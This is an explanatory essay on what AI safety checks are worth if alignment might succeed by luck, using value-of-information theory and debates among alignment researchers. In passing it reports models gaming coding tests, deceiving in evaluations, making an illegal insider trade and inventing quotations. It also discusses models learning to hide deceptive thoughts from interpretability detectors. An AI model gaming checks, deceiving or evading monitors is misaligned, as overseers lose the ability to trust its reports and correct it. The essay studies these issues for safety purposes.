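# What safety verification is worth if AI alignment might succeed by luck

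## Being safe and being known to be safe

AI safety verification means gathering evidence on whether an AI system is safe. The evidence can come from testing the system's behaviour, inspecting its internals or, in principle, formal proof, and it need not amount to certainty. A system can be safe without any such evidence, much as a bridge built by rule of thumb can stand for centuries although nobody calculated its loads. Developers and researchers disagree about what verification is worth when a system is safe anyway.

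Suppose a company has just trained a system that can do most of the work of its research staff. The system is aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody has tested. It is also safe, which here means only that it would not cause a catastrophe if the company deployed it, whether or not anyone knows this. The company has not confirmed that the system is safe. Its testers found nothing alarming in their scenarios, but they cannot rule out that a system with quite different aims would have produced the same results.

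The facts and the evidence can combine in four ways, and each looks different on paper:

| | The evidence shows which it is | The evidence does not show which it is |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is safe** | Clean results, on tests that an unsafe system would very probably have failed. Staff can explain to an outsider why they are deploying. | Clean or mixed results, on tests that an unsafe system might well have passed. Staff argue about what the results mean. |
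| **The system is unsafe** | Something turns up, such as sabotage in a test task. The company retrains the system or shelves it. | Clean or mixed results, on tests that an unsafe system might well have passed. Staff argue about what the results mean. |

The entries in the right-hand column are identical because, when the evidence cannot separate a safe system from an unsafe one, both lead to the same reports and the same meetings inside the company. The difference emerges only after deployment, if at all. The left-hand column is also less reassuring than it looks, because tests err. A test may declare an unsafe system safe (a false pass) or a safe system unsafe (a false alarm), so a company with a clean report cannot tell from the report alone which row it is in.

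At least one developer expects to be unsure whether its models are aligned. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lays out a plan for the first systems with the abilities of human experts. Staff would train a model and audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as needed and try again. They would stop when the model appeared well aligned "as best we can tell", and keep monitoring it after release. Ideally, they would understand alignment well enough to be confident that a procedure that seems to have worked really has. The essay calls it unlikely that researchers will get that far in time, and "even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded".

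The plan is therefore a bet, since Anthropic will be able to see whether the warning signs stop after a reasonable number of rounds but will have to infer whether their absence means that the model is aligned. The author concedes that this largely gives up highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and expects the understanding behind these systems to be more like today's machine-learning engineering than today's aerospace engineering.

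### Alignment, verification and assurance

Even an aligned system can be unsafe, because people can do great harm by misusing it. A misaligned one may be harmless because it is weak or because its operators keep it away from anything important. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), mentions an agent that fails to clean a room the way its owner wants, which is misaligned behavior but poses no great danger.

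The most important part of the definition of alignment is the clause about untested situations. Ji and colleagues recount an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers reward an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had required the same play throughout training, so nobody could have told from the training record which goal the agent had learned. An agent that happened to learn the intended goal would have had the same record. It would have been aligned, at least in this small respect, but its makers could not have known that before they moved the coin.

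Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe and the work of obtaining that confidence. Verification provides the evidence, which developers can present in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Engineers in other industries used the word "assurance" long before AI researchers did, both for building dependable systems and for justifying confidence in them. It became a separate part of AI safety in 2018, when Pedro Ortega and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team published a post that divided the field's problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the scheme. In its programme, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means "monitoring, understanding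 and controlling" what it does before and during operation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories to explain AI safety.

In 2019 the organisers drew the categories a little differently from how one would expect now. They put verification under robustness. Under assurance they put both interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and the problem of how to interrupt a running system that has learned to avoid interruption. An off-switch gives control over a system but no evidence that it is safe, so this early use of "assurance" covered more than finding out whether a system is safe. Ji and colleagues make a distinction that suits the present question better. They call the training that makes systems aligned "forward alignment", and the work of gaining evidence about alignment, and governing systems accordingly,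 "backward alignment". Assurance belongs to backward alignment.

### What "by luck" means

Alignment by default is the hypothesis that ordinary training methods yield aligned systems without special effort. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defended a related but looser claim in a 2023 essay, *Success without dignity*. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research community concerned with catastrophic AI risk grew no larger or more influential and made no very surprising discoveries. For systems of roughly human level, he found it plausible that alignment would be easy or even no problem at all, and also plausible that it would be "fiendishly hard". He still considered danger likely by default, but his starting point was that "luck could be enough", and he thought the burden of proof lay with people who were sure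 of disaster.

The outcome depends, in his account, on several things that are hard to predict:

- how accurate the feedback in training is, and so how far a system can do better by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering its supervisors;
- whether a system more naturally learns to do what the supervisor is hoping for, as most people would understand that, or to do whatever earns the most reward;
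- whether supervisors approve each step the system takes or only the result of a long series of steps that nobody watched;
- how natural or necessary it is for a very capable system to form ambitious goals.

In 2023 Karnofsky thought the conditions for alignment succeeding by luck looked fairly favourable. The best models of the day had learned mostly by predicting text, from which they might have picked up human concepts such as what a supervisor means by a request. They had learned only a little by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. He guessed that reinforcement learning's share would grow, which he saw as a change for the worse, and it did grow. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher and for years one of the optimists, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that reinforcement learning had become "a much bigger deal", and that early models trained heavily in this way had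 shown worrying signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 deceived at high rates in evaluations. Yet Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes more capable models as doing better on several measures of alignment, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. These are the impressions of people close to the work, and they cover only behaviour that somebody has checked.

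Effort matters as well as luck, though people disagree about how much each contributes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Karnofsky likewise wrote that his essay was not meant to make anyone relax, and that some of the interventions he had in mind would work best combined with a bit of luck.

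Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should think and behave, speaks of luck in a related sense. It also has four combinations: a model may have good or bad values, and it may or may not be "broadly safe", which means roughly that it does not undermine legitimate human oversight. (This is narrower than "safe" as used above.) If a model has bad values but accepts oversight, people have the chance to avert a disaster. If a model has good values but does not accept oversight, people may well avoid a catastrophe, but in that case, Anthropic writes, "we were lucky to do so". The good result is luck because it did not depend on anything the company could have relied on beforehand.

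There is an ambiguity in all this talk of luck. Before a training run the result is open. The data, the rewards and even the random numbers that set the network's starting state may push the system towards one set of aims or another, and the company may get a good draw or a bad one. When training ends, the draw is over. If the head of safety then puts the chance that the system is safe at 80%, she is describing the state of her evidence, and not a system that is safe on four days out of five. More testing can move her figure up or down, but it leaves the system as it was. (Strictly, one has to hold the planned deployment fixed for this, since whether a system causes a catastrophe also depends on who uses it and for what.)

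Some of what looks like luck before training is uncertainty of this kind. A given training method either tends to produce systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims or it doesn't, whether or not anyone has discovered which.

### The lamp, the flashlight and standing still

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the sum of such facts the "problem profile". It is uncertain and outside anyone's control. His "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid losing control of AI. The overall chance of failure is the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of the probability that each is the real one multiplied by the probability of failing on it. Someone who counts on luck is counting on an easy problem profile, but people's choices can affect only the competence profile.

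Carlsmith uses a deliberately simple model to break down competence. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range, and three "security factors" help. Safety progress widens the range, for instance through better control of a system's motives or tighter limits on what it can do. Risk evaluation tracks where the range and the frontier lie, using tests, forecasts and safety cases. Capability restraint means slowing, pausing or redirecting development to keep the frontier within the range. Carlsmith later wrote a separate essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

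He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave. It is hard to see and gives off poison gas if anything touches it. The explorers carry a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for spotting it. They can also stand still until they have cleared the way. The lamp represents safety progress, the flashlight represents risk evaluation, and standing still represents capability restraint.

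If alignment succeeded by luck, a developer who deployed a model without checking it would be as safe as one with excellent verification methods. But a developer who knew the model could be misaligned, and who held back whenever its safety was uncertain, would lose time guarding against a danger that wasn't there. Better verification would prevent that loss. Anthropic accepts a similar loss in its constitution, which says that even if Anthropic has succeeded in making a model with trustworthy values, it may impose restrictions that it "would regret if we could better verify Claude's trustworthiness".

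Making AI systems safe and knowing when they are safe are less separate in practice than the image of the lamp and the flashlight suggests. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the two are closely related. The Bumpers essay gives an example from Anthropic, whose evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on coding tasks. Staff then adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem. The evaluations alone did not change the model, but Anthropic released a better one because it acted on them.

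Decision theorists measure what a check contributes in this way by its value of information, which is the expected result of choosing after seeing the evidence minus the expected result of choosing without it. Calculating this requires knowing the developer's default action, meaning whether it would deploy or hold back without the check.

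## The view that checking adds nothing to a system that is already safe

Suppose a developer will deploy its model by default, and the model happens to be safe. Even a perfect check won't change the decision, so the company will have paid only for reassurance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, built an argument on this observation in 2022. He also covered unsafe models, which makes the argument much harder to dismiss.

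He made it in a comment under Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda, then at Anthropic, had collected 19 arguments for thinking that research into the insides of models would reduce existential risk. Four of them matter here:

- Researchers could see why a model gives misaligned answers, which would speed up other alignment research.
- Developers could check a system for misalignment after training it, and deploy it only if they were confident that it was safe. Nanda calls this getting "a Mulligan", a golfer's word for a second try at a bad shot.
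- Developers who could inspect each other's systems would find it easier to trust each other.
- Developers could build the tools into the training process, so that training itself steers the model towards doing things in an aligned way.

A small discussion group gave the whole list off-the-cuff ratings for Nanda, who asked readers not to take them seriously. Speeding up research came first, followed by two kinds of audit. Using the tools in training came thirteenth, and cooperation between developers came last. Among the highly rated ideas, people disagreed most about auditing a fully trained model. Nanda was much more excited about it than about using the tools in training, and Shah held the reverse view.

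### Shah's argument

Shah's complaint was that auditing a trained model "does not have a great story for wins". With its steps written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A trained model is either safe or deadly, and an audit doesn't change which.
2. If the model is safe, the developer would have deployed it without an audit, and all would have been well.
3. If the model is deadly and an audit reveals this, the developer holds it back.
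4. Some other developer then deploys a deadly model of its own.
5. So the outcome is the same with the audit as without it.

This assumes that audits never err, which makes them look better than they are. A false alarm would keep a safe model off the market, so a real audit could leave the developer of a safe model worse off than no audit at all.

However, Shah's argument depends on unstated assumptions, including that a developer who ran no audit would deploy the model. If the developer would hold back instead, auditing a safe model prevents a needless delay.

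Shah also assumed that rivals were close behind. When a reader asked why someone else would destroy the world, he agreed that he meant by accident. Another capable laboratory would try the same approach, but without the interpretability tools or the care to use them. If the nearest such laboratory were five years behind, holding back would gain five years, which is a long time in this field.

In the argument, the developer can also do nothing with a model that fails an audit except shelve it. If the developer could instead find the fault, fix it and release a safe model, the audit would be very valuable, provided that the developer was quick enough and a rival's dangerous model didn't undo the benefit.

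Shah is right that an audit has no direct effect if the model is safe and the developer would deploy it anyway. But the developer cannot know beforehand that it is in this situation, and the argument for valuing a check by the decisions it might change starts from that uncertainty.

### Using the tools in training instead

Shah did see one way an audit could help. A developer might discover that its model would kill everyone and convince everyone else of this. That would give alignment research more time to catch up, or even solve the problem if the world agreed not to build such systems. He was sceptical about an agreement, especially as the systems become cheaper to build. He also thought too many things had to go right: people would have to be uncertain about the danger beforehand, the tools would have to produce evidence that convinced most of them, and the extra time would have to make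 the difference.

Shah preferred to use the same tools during training. The developer looks for signs of deception while the model is still learning, and training pushes the model away from them. He gave two conditions for this to work: the model would have become deceptive without the tools, which the audit scenario also requires, and the tools remove the deception. If both hold, a model that would have been deadly is safe, and the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company.

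Counting conditions is a crude way to compare plans, because a plan that needs three likely conditions can be more likely to succeed than one that needs two unlikely ones. Shah made this point and added that a developer could do both. He would put everything into training only if he had to choose.

A lot depends on whether the tools would remove the deception. Nanda suspected that they would stop working if they were used in training, because the model would then get feedback on its internal representations and could learn to disguise its thoughts. Normally it gets no such feedback, so it has no occasion to learn this. He imagined sophisticated aliens reading his mind, and said he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that their instruments would miss. One commenter thought the analogy was backwards, and that a powerful model would be more like an adult whose mind a group of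 five-year-olds was trying to read. People on Shah's side of the discussion hoped the tools would catch deception early, since an unsophisticated deceiver couldn't fool them and training has to produce one before it can produce a sophisticated deceiver that could.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical example. A developer has a list of ideas for training aligned AI, and an idea picked at random yields an aligned model one time in ten. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails there is a very similar misaligned model that passes.

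If the developer trains the model to pass the test, MacDermott expects it to pass but still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned, because training will have turned misalignment that the test could detect into misalignment that it can't. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another idea from the list, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Among 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass, but 90 of the 900 misaligned models would pass too.

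This contradicts Shah on both points, since the failed tests are useful and training on the test doesn't help. The procedure is also expensive. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one it could keep, and a company with close rivals may not have the time. The gain also shrinks quickly under weaker assumptions. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, MacDermott calculates that the procedure produces an aligned model only 2% of the time.

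The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a guess about how training would go, and at least one experiment came out better than that guess would suggest. Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes it in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). Cundy and Gleave trained lie detectors that read a model's internals, then trained the model with rewards based on what the detectors showed. The rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%. By his account, the detectors kept working even though Cundy and Gleave didn't update them as the model changed. He is surprised that it was so easy. It may not always be, because he also thinks the model in this experiment had reason to believe its users wanted the lies, and a model with aims of its own might resist more.

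*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, questions the sharp line between training and checking. It points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough measures of alignment. A developer has to decide which ones to train on and which to keep for checking, and training on a measure makes it less useful for checking.

### Can a failed audit help?

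MacDermott's developer gets an aligned model by trying again, an approach that a commenter had objected to in the 2022 discussion. The commenter wrote that you can get a coin to land heads by flipping it again whenever it lands tails, but that AI projects are not independent flips, because a developer that doesn't understand what went wrong will get the same bad result the next time. On this view, audits are of little use to moderately skilled developers. They suit developers who already have good reason to think they are doing things right and who want quality control, and these developers will rarely find a fault.

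A reader of MacDermott's post raised much the same problem, arguing that there is a decent chance that alignment is easy and many of the ideas on the list will work, and a decent chance that it is hard and basically none will. A reply under the post said that testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't, and that even if alignment is easy, probably not every idea will work. That seems right, but it doesn't change the worst case Shah described.

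The coin comparison also assumes that developers learn little from a failure beyond the fact that it happened. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, suggests that they can learn more. Researchers who can detect misalignment can try ways of preventing or removing it and see which work. But a good result on the detector may mean either that they have removed the fault or that they have removed only the sign of it, so the method is more useful when the detector is harder to fool.

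Another participant in the 2022 discussion questioned the assumption about rivals. Interpretability tools might become so widely available that every major laboratory used them routinely, in which case the rival would find the fault in its own model. One laboratory might also have enough of a lead to try again after a failed audit. Or it could tell the others which design or training method kept producing clearly unsafe models, and they might take the warning seriously. Shah agreed with all of this. He was more excited about using the tools in training, but he hadn't meant that audits were useless.

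These replies all concern what happens when a developer finds that its model is dangerous, so they don't address the claim that an audit does nothing for a model that was safe all along. The best reply to that claim comes from Shah himself, who added a note to his comment in March 2023 saying that he had undersold audits. He reasoned that if other people know a developer audits its models deeply, they will worry less that it is about to release something risky, and so will be less likely to race to beat it. He had no strong opinion on how such effects would play out, but they seemed important to him. If rivals do respond this way, a clean audit of a safe model can make the world safer by changing what they do, even if the model itself doesn't change.

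### If safety is likely anyway

Shah's argument doesn't depend on how common safe models are. People who expect alignment by default can make a simpler case against spending much on verification. They can argue that most of the systems checked will be safe, and that the money and talent could do more good elsewhere. Few people could have made this case in 2020, when John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* put the chance of alignment by default at about 10%, but by late 2025 some alignment researchers could.

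Garriga-Alonso is one of them, although he says he is not fully convinced. He observes that models have only got better at following their developers' intent as companies have applied more and more reinforcement learning. He also discusses an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade on an inside tip. He thinks the model was doing what its managers seemed to want while leaving them free to deny it. The rate of the behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the experimenters' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He thinks that models learn what is good and bad from the text they are first trained on, and that they then need only a small push towards the good.

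One objection is that the models of the time were too weak to take over and so had no reason to try. Garriga-Alonso answers that they were also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody had found any there. He concludes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice", and wants people to turn to factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the risk of someone becoming a permanent ruler. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

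Garriga-Alonso still wants developers to do "all the obvious things" and to watch for signs of trouble. Developers can learn only from the failures they notice, and one of his reasons for optimism, which Transformer quotes, is that they can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes.

The same is true of a more sweeping version from outside the field. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Nicholas Decker holds that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one", and he opposes a proposal to pause AI development so that researchers can work on alignment. But he compares AI safety to aviation safety, which involves a lot of verification. Engineers test aircraft before anything goes wrong, inspect engines for metal fatigue and fix each problem as it turns up.

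*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends a weaker claim, that ordinary training could plausibly be enough. In one of the futures it describes, developers train AI agents on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year, and can still reliably check that the agents follow instructions. The agents then build slightly more capable successors that people can also trust, and those build the next generation. Critics in the comments replied that this assumes the hard part. One wrote that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and that it would be much harder to tell whether an agent doing alignment research was improving oversight or escaping it.

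So these optimists would mostly cut back on theory and pauses, and they count on routine testing to continue. *Senses of alignment by default* uses a separate term, "tractable alignment", for the view that alignment will not come by default but can be achieved with a realistic amount of targeted work. Some of what people now call alignment by default looks closer to tractable alignment, since the good outcome depends on somebody finding and fixing the faults.

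People also disagree about how well aligned current models are. Readers of *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* on the forum LessWrong gave counterexamples. One cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model gamed the tests on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when told to say so if a task could not be done. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. A long argument followed over whether this was lying or ordinary error.

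Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says that to succeed at tasks that are very difficult or not easy to check, models sometimes do things nobody intended. The author adds that people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks probably see less of this. If so, the people with the best impression of current models may be those whose work is easiest to check, and their impression is poor evidence about what models do when checking is hard.

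Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman, and Ryan Greenblatt expects much of what works now to fail once they are. Dalrymple's lower estimate of the chance of extinction is still one in 20, which Transformer notes is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. Someone who accepts that figure can think alignment by default is very likely and still want to pay for a check, if the check has a reasonable chance of detecting a misaligned system and the developer would act on the result.

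## The view that a check is worth the decisions it changes

A developer that thinks its system is very probably safe still has to decide how much to spend on checking it. In the 1960s, decision theorists developed a general method for calculating the value of information. On their view, a check is worth nothing if it could not change what the developer does.

The method comes from business rather than engineering or safety. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for a research programme at Harvard Business School that aimed to help administrators make wiser decisions. They distinguished the value of perfect information from the value of a sample, which can mislead, and calculated a sample's net gain by subtracting the cost of taking it from its value.

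Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy*, a later retelling, gives his main example. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and it can't see the other bids. How much it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest of them depends on what it would do with the answer. If that bid is well above the company's costs, the company can bid just below it and win the contract at a good price. If that bid is below the company's costs, the company can't win profitably anyway.

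Howard imagined buying the truth from a clairvoyant, and teachers still use the idea. *Value of Information*, Gross's lecture for engineering students at the University of Illinois, defines perfect information as the advice of an expert who is always right. No real check is that good, so a check can be worth at most what one should pay the clairvoyant to answer the same question.

The general formula is:

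> value of a check = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here each eₖ is a possible result of the check, P(eₖ) is its probability, and EU(a) is the expected value of taking action a. The sum is the expected value of waiting for the result and then choosing the best action given that result. The last term is the expected value of choosing now.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gains 100 if it deploys a safe system, loses 1,000 if it deploys an unsafe one, and neither gains nor loses if it holds back. All the figures in this example are illustrative. If p is the probability that the system is safe, deploying has an expected value of 100p − 1,000(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above the break-even probability of 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

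The company's head of safety puts the chance that the system is safe at 0.80. She estimates that deploying would be worth 80 − 200 = −120, so without a check she would not deploy. With a perfect check she would deploy only if the system was safe, which gives an expected value of 0.80 × 100 = 80, so the check is worth 80 to her. All of this value comes from the case where the system is safe, because she would not have deployed an unsafe system even without the check.

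The head of product puts the chance that the system is safe at 0.95. By his estimate, deploying without a check is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so he would do it. With a perfect check, he would deploy only if the system were safe, which is worth 95. The check is therefore worth 95 − 45 = 50 to him, all of it from avoiding the loss if the system is unsafe.

Now suppose the system is in fact safe. A perfect check then gives the head of safety the whole benefit of deployment, 100, because she would not have deployed the system without it. It gives the head of product nothing, because he would have deployed anyway. Shah's argument that an audit does nothing for a safe model therefore holds for the head of product but not for the head of safety.

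A perfect check is worth most to a developer who is undecided about release. Below the break-even probability, it is worth 100p, which rises with the developer's confidence because the check is more likely to clear the system for release. Above that probability, it is worth 1,000(1 − p), which falls as confidence grows because there is less likely to be a disaster to prevent. The value peaks at about 91, where the two formulas meet. For a developer who is 99.5% sure, the check is worth at most 5.

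*The Value of Knowledge*, a 1990 essay by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, plots the expected value of the best available action against the probability of one of two possible findings. With the figures above, the line would be flat at zero up to a probability of 0.91 and then rise steeply to 100. A straight line joining its two ends gives the expected value for someone who will learn the truth before acting. The gap between the two lines is the value of finding out, which is zero at both ends because the finding is already certain there.

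The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company would bear only 200 of the 1,000 loss and other people would bear the rest. The company's break-even probability is then about 0.67, so it would deploy at 0.80. A perfect check would be worth 40 to the company but 200 to everyone together, so a company that counted only its own gains and losses would spend too little on checking.

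### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the company has, instead of a clairvoyant, a test that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe systems pass. The head of safety estimates a 72% chance that the system is safe and passes, and a 4% chance that it is unsafe and passes. A pass would raise her probability of safety from 0.80 to 0.72/0.76, or about 0.95, and she would deploy. A fail would lower it to one third, and she would hold back. The test is worth 72 − 40 = 32 to her.

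The head of product would deploy after a pass and hold back after a failure, because a failure would lower his probability that the system is safe from 0.95 to about 0.70. The test would prevent 80% of the unsafe deployments, an expected gain of 40, but it would also stop 10% of the safe ones, an expected loss of 9.5. Its value to him is therefore 30.5. If the system is safe, however, the test can only cause a false alarm, for an average loss of 10.

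The head of safety and the head of product disagree about whether to deploy the system, but either of them should pay up to about 30 for the test if the decision were theirs. If the head of product has the last word, the test is worth more by the head of safety's estimate. She expects that he would deploy without the test, at a loss of 120, and that following its result would bring a gain of 32, so the test is worth 152 if he follows it.

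Now suppose that 50% of unsafe systems pass. A pass raises the head of safety's probability that the system is safe only to 0.88, still below break-even. She would hold back whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to her. It is still worth 15.5 to the head of product, because a failed test would lower his probability to 0.79 and stop him from deploying.

| Probability that the system is safe | Default action | Value of a perfect check | Value if 20% of unsafe systems pass | Value if 50% of unsafe systems pass |
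|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Hold back | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Hold back | 80 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Deploy | 50 | 30.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.995 | Deploy | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The better of the two imperfect tests can change the decision only if the developer's initial probability of safety is between about 0.69 and 0.99. Below that range, even a pass doesn't justify deployment. Above it, the developer would treat a failure as a probable false alarm and deploy anyway. At 0.995, for example, a failed test leaves the probability of safety at about 0.96, still above break-even. But few people could have good grounds for such a high figure before testing a new kind of system.

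A developer can therefore learn a lot from a test that is still worthless for the decision at hand. In MacDermott's example, a pass raised the chance that a model was aligned from 10% to 50%. If we treat "aligned" as "safe" for now, a company with the stakes assumed here would still hold that model back. A second pass, on another test of the same accuracy, would bring the chance to 90%, just short of break-even, and a third would bring it to almost 99%.

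So valuing tests one at a time can be a mistake. On its own, the weak test that half of unsafe systems pass is worth nothing to the head of safety, and neither is a second test just like it. If she runs both and deploys only if the system passes both, the pair is worth 14.8. This assumes that the tests err independently, so an unsafe system that has passed one is no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the other. If the same trick gets a system through both, the second pass adds nothing.

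These values don't include the cost of testing. If the better test would delay the release by several months and cost the company 40, neither the head of safety nor the head of product should run it. Either could still reasonably wait for a perfect check at the same cost.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that testing can't do more harm than good on average, provided that the evidence is free and a single decision-maker updates correctly on it. This holds even though a fairly good test makes things worse for a lucky developer who would have deployed anyway.

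Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On this view, a horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Since both probabilities are correct, Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the one that uses more evidence.

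Good's reply took three pages. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Without the evidence, the decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected value. This is the default action.
2. With the evidence, the decision-maker could still ignore it and take the default action whatever it showed. Averaged over all the possible results, this policy has exactly the same expected value as not looking.
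3. A decision-maker who uses the evidence takes the best action for each result. In the light of that result, this action is at least as good as the default action.
4. The average over all the results is therefore at least as high as it would have been without looking. It is strictly higher if some result that might really occur would make another action better than the default.

The mathematical core is that adding up the largest entries of several columns gives at least as much as the largest row total. For the head of product and the better test, the rows are the two actions and the columns are the two results. Each entry is the probability of the result multiplied by the expected value of the action given that result:

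| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | 75.5 | −30.5 | 45 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, he has to choose one row for both columns, and the best he can do is 45. With it, he can choose a row for each column and get 75.5 + 0 = 75.5. The difference is 30.5, as before.

Others found the result before Good. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and Good credited part of his own treatment to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who argued for the value of evidence in 1931. In 1986 Skyrms came across an even earlier version in Cambridge, in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930.

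Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must not disturb the thing the decision is about. He illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The decision-maker must also update by Bayes' rule, choose the best action afterwards, and be certain beforehand of doing both. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false", and people who think checks can do harm start from the cases where these assumptions fail.

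Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker learns some fact for certain, such as "the system passed". Evidence about AI systems is often vaguer. After a week of studying a model's internals, a researcher may raise her probability that it is safe from 0.80 to 0.90 without being able to write down any one fact that she learned. Graves showed, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, that free evidence of this uncertain kind can't lower expected value either.

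### The value beforehand and the value afterwards

Good's theorem is about what a decision-maker can expect from a check before seeing the result, which can differ greatly from what the check ends up contributing. The next table shows the average effect of a check in each case, compared with what the same person would have done without it. The test is the one that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe systems pass.

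| | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe | Expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of safety (0.80), perfect check** | +100 | 0 | 80 |
| **Head of product (0.95), perfect check** | 0 | +1,000 | 50 |
| **Head of safety (0.80), imperfect test** | +90 | −200 | 32 |
| **Head of product (0.95), imperfect test** | −10 | +800 | 30.5 |

The minus signs are compatible with the theorem, because in each row the gains outweigh the losses when both are weighted by their probabilities. But if the system is unsafe, a cautious developer really is worse off with the imperfect test than without it, since one unsafe system in five will pass and she will then deploy it.

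Checking adds nothing to a system that is already safe, which is why the first row of the head of product's table contains a zero, but he can't know beforehand that this entry applies. Someone looking back after ten years without an accident may conclude that the money was wasted. In a sense they will be right, but that doesn't mean the decision to spend it was wrong.

Hosiasson imagined somebody making a long series of bets, using probabilities that matched how often the events really occurred. Torsell explains that starting with more evidence would always leave such a bettor with actual results at least as good, not just expected ones. A company that makes thousands of small decisions about ordinary software is roughly in this position. But if a company is deciding whether to deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe, it has no such series to average over, and nobody has a record of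 frequencies to check its probability of 0.95 against. The company may still have good reason to go by expected value, but the check's expected value could come entirely from a case that never occurs.

### If a rival deploys anyway

Shah objected that holding back a dangerous model achieves nothing if somebody else then releases another one. To include this in the example, suppose that when the company holds back an unsafe system, a rival deploys an equally dangerous one with probability q, and that the company minds the damage just as much whoever causes it. Holding back an unsafe system then prevents an expected loss of 1,000(1 − q) instead of 1,000, and a perfect check is worth 50(1 − q) to the head of product. Its value falls to 25 if there is an even chance that a rival deploys, and to zero if a rival is certain to, as Shah argued.

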